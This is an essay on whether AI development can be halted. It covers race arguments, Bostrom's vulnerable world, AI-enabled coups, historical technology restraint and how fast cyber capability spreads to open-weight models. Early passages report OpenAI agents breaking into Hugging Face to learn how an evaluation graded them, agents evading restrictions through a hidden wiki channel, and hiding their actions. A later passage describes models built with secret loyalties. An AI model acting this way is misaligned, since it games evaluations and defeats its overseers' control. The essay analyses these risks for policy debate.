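The case for correcting AI after it is built holds only if errors appear early, damage builds up gradually, and no system can successfully resist correction. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argued that if it broke traffic laws or tried to steal paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with anything important.

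In 2026, OpenAI's agents did harm during that kind of early trial when they broke into Hugging Face's systems to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because it can be far better at some tasks than at others. In 2025 they had expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders. They now think more capable agents could plausibly upset that balance, and they want urgent action.

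They don't conclude that the general view was wrong. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. They want more research on controlling agents, and standards that make companies use the methods researchers have already developed. They also see support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done.

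There is some evidence for that, but it is limited. OpenAI's delay in understanding what the agents had done was short enough in this case, but might not be with more capable agents. Some of the agents had also begun to get round their restrictions by using an old wiki to communicate. Investigators can study only the agents they catch, so a record of only clumsy agents could mean either that all agents are clumsy or that the skilful ones went unnoticed.

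In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic doesn't show that such a break has happened. But it makes his admission about development more important, because slow adoption can't give anyone time to correct a system that becomes dangerous inside a laboratory, before it has any customers.

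## The views that a general stop should not be the aim

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously still don't want everyone to stop building it. Some think a halt would only change who builds advanced AI, probably for the worse. Others worry more about whoever would have to enforce the halt.

### The race with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists, so that a country could do decades of military research in a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when, he thinks, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours and lost 292 people, while he puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to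 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

A treaty to stop would be very fragile, because any government that believed in superintelligence enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating. Aschenbrenner calls the hope of such a treaty "fanciful". He wants the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that they can slow down at the most dangerous moment and still be in front. A two-year lead would let them spend six months on safety, but a two-month lead would leave no time for that. The United States would also use its lead to make other countries follow safety rules, as he thinks it did with nuclear weapons.

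Aschenbrenner's plan depends on America having a real lead over China. But he warned that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, or even the finished weights. If so, going faster does not help America stay ahead until the laboratories are secure, because China can take whatever they develop. He also had money at stake. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund alongside the essays for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

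### Amodei's case against a halt

Anthropic's chief executive also fears that authoritarian governments will build advanced AI first, but he wants the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) says that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers could not have used the time well. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

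He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and two developments in 2026 convinced him that they need time to do so: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes developers could greatly reduce the danger by spending even an extra year or two on alignment.

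In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

These reasons apply to different kinds of halt. The fear of authoritarian states is a reason for democracies not to stop alone, but it doesn't count against a halt that China also observed. The benefits are a good reason not to give up AI forever, but a weaker reason not to delay it. The belief that developers can build AI safely matters most, because if nobody could control the result, it would make little difference who had built it. None of these reasons shows that stopping is infeasible. To show that, he would also need to claim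 that so many companies and governments can now build powerful AI that they can't all be restrained, and he does say that there are "a sizable number" of them.

Amodei's defence of Anthropic's existence is also in tension with the idea that others will carry on regardless. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If Anthropic can influence how its rivals build AI that much, it might also have some influence over whether they pause. But a company gives up much less by copying a practice that attracts staff than by abandoning a product, so Anthropic's influence may not extend to a pause.

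### How "someone will build it" can make itself true

Many of the people who say that someone will build advanced AI anyway run AI companies or advise governments. Their decisions help determine whether it happens, although people often talk about it as if it were outside anyone's control. If a government races to build advanced AI because it expects its rival to do so, it gives the rival the same reason to race.

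Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay that, as of 2024, China had not yet made a full AI effort. American companies had bet far more on AI, and he thought Chinese models were at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected dramatic progress, much of it American, to "wake up" the Chinese government, and he wanted the United States to prepare as though a full Chinese effort were certain. But an American sprint would have been one of the most likely ways to provoke that effort. Amodei admits a milder version of this problem when he writes that Anthropic can set a better example if it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

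Racing also affects how carefully people build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which competing AI developers skimp on safety precautions to finish first. So even someone who is sure that AI is coming, and cares only about how carefully people build it, has a reason to want less racing.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to both sides. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom points out in his paper on the vulnerable world that they kept working after Germany's defeat. But another rival did appear. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom cites a historian's view that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies.

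The best defence of the inevitability argument is that one country cannot end a race just by recognising that fear is driving it. If American companies stopped, companies elsewhere might carry on for profit or prestige. This is a serious objection to stopping alone, but it does little to weaken the case for seeking a joint halt, because an agreement would be meant to change what each side expects the other to do.

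The claim that someone will eventually build advanced AI does not imply that anyone should build it now. Bostrom observes that even if people are bound to develop every possible technology, the order and timing still matter. For instance, it is better to have a vaccine before someone makes the disease.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains much of the case for fearing a power that could stop AI everywhere, although Bostrom wrote it partly to point out a reason in favour of such a power. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

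His hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

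The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
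- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom finds most of the remedies he considers inadequate as general solutions. Secrecy would probably fail, as it does in his story of the easily made atomic bomb. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Making people kinder would hardly help if a single exception could cause a catastrophe. He concludes that only extremely effective preventive policing combined with strong global governance would protect against most "black balls", his term for technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

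To illustrate intensive policing, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

Bostrom recognises that these measures could do terrible harm. Such surveillance could protect a dictator from rebellion or let an intolerant majority persecute everyone else. A world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a bad enough ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Waiting until the system was needed might also be impossible, since building it would take years and the warning might come only hours ahead. A government could build it early and keep it switched off, but he admits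 that even this would make oppression more likely, and he reaches no overall verdict.

Whether stopping AI would require anything like this depends on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous system. As long as it takes a huge cluster of chips, a regime like Barnett's can leave people's homes alone, which is the best reply to the fear of tyranny. But if the computing power needed keeps falling at the rate he cites, inspectors would have to monitor smaller machines and more people each year, or give up. So the fear of tyranny is a much stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause of a few years.

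### Defensive acceleration and open weights

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make dangerous technologies survivable without a central authority. He complains that too many plans from both camps in the AI debate involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", according to Unchained. He calls his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential.

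In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) revisits his proposal from a year earlier to speed up technologies that are better for defence than for attack, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. His examples include open-source vaccines and more attention to clean indoor air. He compares the protection he wants to that of democratic Switzerland rather than that of a feudal lord's castle.

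Bostrom anticipated this approach and favours it as a way of gaining time. But he thinks it can't solve a problem in which attack keeps its advantage even after both sides have fully developed their technology. Clean air protects people from an engineered virus whoever made it, but an equivalent protection against an AI that nobody can control is harder to name. Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. The cryptocurrency site Coinlive reports that his essay also proposes legal liability for those who build, supply and use AI, and a global "soft pause" working through industrial computing hardware. He therefore doesn't rule out having the means to stop AI, but he objects to putting them in a few hands.

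Supporters of open-weight models want to spread power even more widely. They see the permanence of a release, which worries other people, as a safeguard against monopoly. But criminals can keep the model too, and whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies.

### AI-enabled coups

Concentrated AI could be dangerous even inside a democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note that even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems replaced those people, a leader could make the systems loyal to one person. An AI company's chief executive could also give the systems a secret loyalty by telling the company's AI researchers to build it into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army would deploy some of them.

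A small group could also gain exclusive access to AI better than any human expert at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run millions or billions of copies, if AI by then used computation as efficiently as a human brain. They consider a coup significantly more likely if only one project is developing frontier AI, and advise governments to avoid centralising development unless this is needed to reduce other risks. They recommend sharing AI with auditors, legislators from several parties and other independent groups rather than releasing everything, and giving hacking abilities to defenders before sharing them more widely.

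All of these dangers require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025, so a ban that everyone obeyed would also prevent AI-enabled coups. But a ban with exemptions could create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about, for example if a government banned private development but continued its own military project.

Racing to build AGI could also create the all-powerful enforcer that leads some people to oppose a general stop. In an invented scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, fear of China leads the American government to merge all the country's AI development into a single project. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government. Aschenbrenner's plan calls for something close to such an enforcer,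 since the United States would have to be strong enough to impose its safety rules on everyone else.

### The cost of never building

A permanent ban could also cause an irreversible loss. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom describes stars burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. On this view, every delay in developing technology means fewer such lives, but even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing humanity's whole future. This reasoning is an argument against never building advanced AI, and for waiting as long as waiting makes success more likely.

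In his latest paper on timing, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is much less patient, because he considers only people who are already alive. He responds to the slogan that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to risk an operation.

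In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

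that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same sum would give a limit of 33%.

In later versions of the model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk. In most cases the best delay is then no more than a few years, and the best time for it is after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they fully deploy it. They can learn more then because they can test the actual system. This supports a short, late pause, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that such a system might already be impossible to stop.

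In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects strongly that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, so including them would greatly lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom acknowledges the gap in a preface to the online version, where he warns that finding the best date overall would mean considering other important factors. Haggstrom also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

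The calculation also assumes that only superintelligence can greatly extend lives soon. Bostrom finds that if other medical advances sharply reduced death rates first, people who cared enough about the distant future would be willing to wait much longer.

He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone choosing it. The leaders in each generation would usbe neither very old nor very ill, so they might prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks a strictly enforced global ban is the kind of pause most likely to last forever, because there would be no competitors to end it. A company that pauses while ahead, by contrast, has to decide again when a competitor catches up. A later generation could still repeal the ban, which is Aguirre's reason for preferring delay, but repeal would not help the people who had died waiting.

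## Whether a known technology has ever been given up or held back

Bostrom's remark that people can invent but cannot un-invent is partly a claim about history. People have never forgotten that atomic bombs are possible, but engineers have lost the skill of making some bomb parts, one government has dismantled bombs it built itself, and scientists have sometimes declined to do experiments they knew how to do.

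### Skill that nobody wrote down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could uninvent the bomb in an "important (though qualified) sense". Building one takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and pass on in person. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do and few can explain. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols and copy, including computer files, according to their definition as quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. If the last weapons designers died without training anyone, the physics textbooks would survive, but a new team would have to work out much of the craft again.

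Some of their best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers had Stalin's full backing but took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had asked for 70 people and needed many times that number.

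Britain had a design for the bomb and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how they wrote a manual from memory and hoped to skip most of the work. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The explosive charges that had to squeeze the core evenly kept shrinking out of shape in their moulds, so the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Britain took five years, and its bomb differed significantly from the one it had meant to copy.

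MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers, who insisted that computer simulations could not replace experienced judgement. Most of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to say that judgement fades without testing. MacKenzie acknowledges this but replies that the minority who wanted a ban also did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

Other facts count against a strong version of the argument. Foreign programmes seem to have succeeded at their first test, even those with little or no contact with earlier designers. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs did so faster than the United States had. The long development times also include time spent producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so they don't show how long design alone would take. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed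 an atomic bomb*, three students worked part-time for three years and submitted a design in 1967 that a professional told them would have made "a pretty impressive bang". They did not have to build it, though, and manufacturing had caused much of the trouble in the Soviet and British programmes.

Later nuclear weapons programmes could buy machines that earlier ones had to invent. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras and found useful computer programs, but by 1991 it still had no finished bomb design, which inspectors blamed on a shortage of skilled people. One of its designs was so unstable that an inspector worried it could explode if it fell off a desk.

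MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction. After a long enough gap, rebuilding a nuclear arsenal would take so much effort that intelligence agencies might notice in time. He doesn't claim that rebuilding would be impossible, since people would know that it could be done, workers in nuclear power would have some of the skills, and a group that got hold of plutonium or enriched uranium might settle for a crude bomb. Forgetting how to build the weapons would give other countries time to react, provided they also kept control of the materials.

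### Fogbank

The United States has accidentally lost some of its knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Fogbank, a material whose composition is secret, is used in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

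NNSA recognised the risk when it began refurbishing the warhead in 2000. It considered a substitute for Fogbank that would be cheaper and easier to make, but abandoned the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. In March 2007 it discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed, and the first refurbished warhead arrived a year late, in September 2008. The production problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop the substitute after all.

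NNSA disputed part of this account. In a statement in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. A Los Alamos journal gave an account closer to the auditors'. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes the journal as saying that most of the original personnel "were no longer available" and reports that staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records.

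Lost skill was only part of the problem. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and GAO found that the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. The skill had faded within about twenty years, and a rich government with old records, a pilot plant and a functioning weapons industry took eight years to recover it. A country that had closed its laboratories and destroyed its warheads would probably need longer.

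### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons while its engineers still knew how to make them. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, writes that the government adopted a policy of nuclear deterrence in the late 1970s and went on to complete six bombs. The country was isolated because of its racial policies and feared the Soviet Union and the Cuban troops in Angola, who eventually numbered 50,000.

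By the end of the 1980s the outside threat to South Africa had eased, and the bombs had become, according to Stumpf, superfluous and a possible liability. Soon after taking office in September 1989, President F. W. de Klerk ordered an investigation into dismantling them. Workers began taking the first bomb apart in July 1990, and a retired academic audited the process. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons, having told nobody abroad that it had ever had any.

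In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Olli Heinonen explains that the country's first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left out the weapons programme. In 1992 the agency reported that its calculations of uranium-235 at two enrichment plants did not add up. President de Klerk revealed the bombs in March 1993. Once inspectors included the uranium from the weapons, the total matched what the pilot plant could have produced.

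The IAEA added nuclear weapons specialists to its team, according to von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on nuclear inspections at the agency. South African officials handed over thousands of pages of documents, though they had destroyed other records of the programme. According to South African History Online, the IAEA confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs and a partly built seventh. The agency took until its statement for 2010 to include South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. The delay was partly because this finding requires an additional agreement, which South Africa adopted in 2002.

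South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but according to *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, only the end of the nuclear programme was internationally verified. Inspectors could verify it largely because enriched uranium is hard to make, and the plants that make it leave evidence of how much they could have produced. Nobody could verify the deletion of an AI model in that way.

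The uranium from South Africa's bombs went back to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, and the country kept its nuclear engineers. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, a country has to dismantle the whole system behind the weapons, including its materials, skills and institutions. By that standard, South Africa contained its ability to build bombs more than it reversed it.

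### Asilomar, cloning and mirror life

Molecular biologists paused a new line of research in 1974, soon after learning to join DNA from different organisms. A group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments because the altered bacteria might spread disease. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and, in many cases, weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. American funding rules followed in 1976, and officials relaxed them as the fears faded.

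The scientists involved in Asilomar gave up very little, although it is often cited as a model for AI. The pause lasted less than a year, covered only some experiments, and ended with the work going ahead. It also came before companies had invested much in the field. The biologists mostly knew one another and depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the request to pause could have lost colleagues' support and funding.

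Human cloning has so far been held back. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries have since banned the use of cloning to produce a child, and nobody is known to have done it. The ban has been fairly easy to keep because cloning often fails, can produce unhealthy animals, and offers most would-be parents little that other fertility treatments do not. A similar norm against creating gene-edited babies did not hold when a scientist saw more to gain. In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in China, despite broad agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison after the children were born.

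Scientists objected to mirror life before anyone could make it. Most of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that its usual predators might be unable to attack it. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and asked researchers not to try and funders not to pay for it. Some of the 38 had been working towards mirror cells themselves. Scientists and others continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025.

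The mirror-life scientists are asking for more than the scientists at Asilomar did, because they want nobody to build the organism at all. But nobody yet sells or depends on mirror organisms, and the scientists would still allow useful work on individual mirror molecules. Their request hasn't yet been tested by a laboratory that could build a mirror bacterium and badly wanted to.

### The Soviet breach and Japan's guns

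The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned biological weapons, then greatly expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

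The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Soviet leaders could therefore expect to gain a military advantage without being caught, and for more than fifteen years they were largely right.

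Writers on AI sometimes cite Japan as proof that a country can give up a powerful weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking until the country had largely returned to the sword. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists this as a 250-year ban on firearms.

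Historians such as David Howell have disputed this picture. The shoguns licensed guns but didn't abolish them, and villagers kept large numbers to drive animals away from their crops. It seems fairer to say that a strong government slowed the development of a weapon it hardly needed during more than two centuries of peace. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's leaders hurried to catch up.

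### Counting the technologies that nobody built

A few famous cases can't show how common restraint is. Maas has looked for more and has a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need investigation. In his essay, he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, or "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

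Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because weapons that exist are easier to remember than weapons that don't. When a government drops a project, later observers may also assume that the project could never have worked. He concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect if they simply followed their interests.

His list, however, combines very different things. He includes the flying shuttle, a weaving tool that nobody introduced until 1733, but people can't restrain a technology that they haven't thought of. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, though the limits of batteries surely mattered too. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Cases like these show that a possible technology can go unused for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence that people would give up one that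 worked well and made money.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then pick promising ones to study. This method can show that such restraint happens, but not how often people give in to temptation.

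*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three cases that Jeffrey Heninger studied. The first is geoengineering, which might bring $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in benefits by limiting global warming and cost about a thousandth as much. The second is nuclear power, where safety regulation has made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

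Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have unusual influence early on, and even a few can matter a great deal. In 2006 the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen broke a near-taboo by publishing a paper on geoengineering, and the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. When countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

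Korzekwa's main reservation is that a faster vaccine, though it would have saved many lives, might not have earned its maker much more money. If nobody who could have acted could have kept most of the gain, the incentive was weaker than one would expect from the trillions at stake.

### What AI shares with these cases

Four conditions seem to have made restraint easier, though none of the successful cases in the table clearly had all of them.

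| Case | Few producers | Visible facilities | Little to gain | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's bombs | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1989 | Not the main reason |
| Pause on DNA experiments | Yes | No | Unclear at the time | Yes |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Yes, so far | Yes, among many experts |
| Soviet biological weapons (failure) | Yes | No | No | Not enough |
| Training frontier AI | Yes | Yes, but their purpose is hard to see | No | Partly |
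| Running a copied AI model | No | Often not | No | Partly |

How much a party had to give up seems to have mattered more than the number of producers or the ease of monitoring them. The Soviet breach happened even though there were few producers, and biologists restrained themselves even though outsiders could not easily monitor their facilities. South Africa gave up weapons it no longer thought it needed, and the biologists at Asilomar gave up a few months of work. The sample is small and not random, but it gives little reason to expect an AI company or a government to abandon its most valuable technology merely because doing so is technically possible.

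AI seems harder to hold back than technologies that were abandoned or restrained in the past. Maas observes that some abandoned technologies needed many years of work before they could become profitable, whereas AI developers can sell what they build along the way. Korzekwa expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than they could have from nuclear power or geoengineering. He also notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If a single system could endanger the whole world, even restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

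Shared fear is more promising. Leaders of the main American developers now ask for limits on their own industry, as the mirror-life scientists did. But those scientists had much less to lose, and they spoke up before anyone had created mirror life.

The argument from tacit knowledge applies to only part of AI. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, and its engineers had to build an industry before they could use it. But a spy who steals a model's weights takes a perfect copy of the finished product. Under MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, the weights are explicit knowledge, even though nobody can read most of what they contain.

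Training a new frontier model still takes skill, some of it probably tacit. If every laboratory stopped for a generation, their successors might struggle as NNSA did with Fogbank. But they would start with more than NNSA had if anyone had kept the code, data and old models, and an AI that could do research might supply some of the missing skill. The skill of making advanced chips may be easier to lose, because much of it lies in the experience of people at a few factories. Losing it would make it harder to train new models and, as existing chips wore out, to run old ones.

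## How quickly AI capability spreads beyond its builders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could write sophisticated exploits (working code for breaking into computer systems) without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Five months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had a similar ability. Its developer, Z.ai, had also limited access at first, letting only selected security partners use the model in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September anyone could download the weights.

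Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months. Most broader comparisons of open and closed models give similar figures.

### Three months behind, or seven

The shortest recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind.

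The lag grew by 29 days only because 29 days had passed. It grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, and then drops, so any single figure depends partly on when it was measured. Raschka's figures for earlier releases range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights appeared in December. These figures don't show the lag steadily shrinking.

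The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on the cybersecurity version of an index that combines many tests into one score. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

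Timing explains part of the difference, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public in October, but it can't explain all of it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi on simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, puts Kimi level with a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Raschka found the same model 64 days behind on general tests.

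The measured lag also depends on the kind of test. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks, but nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI had fewer of the long tests and is less confident in that result. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which outsiders cannot see. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the lag.

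All these estimates start from the day a company released its closed model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that wants to contain an ability therefore has somewhat longer than the published lag, unless someone steals the model first.

### Why a release is final

Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). If each took half a byte to store, the model would take up 1.5 terabytes, which someone with a home connection of one gigabit per second could download in under four hours. A developer that regretted releasing the weights would have to withdraw them within that time, and even then could not be sure that no one had already finished a copy.

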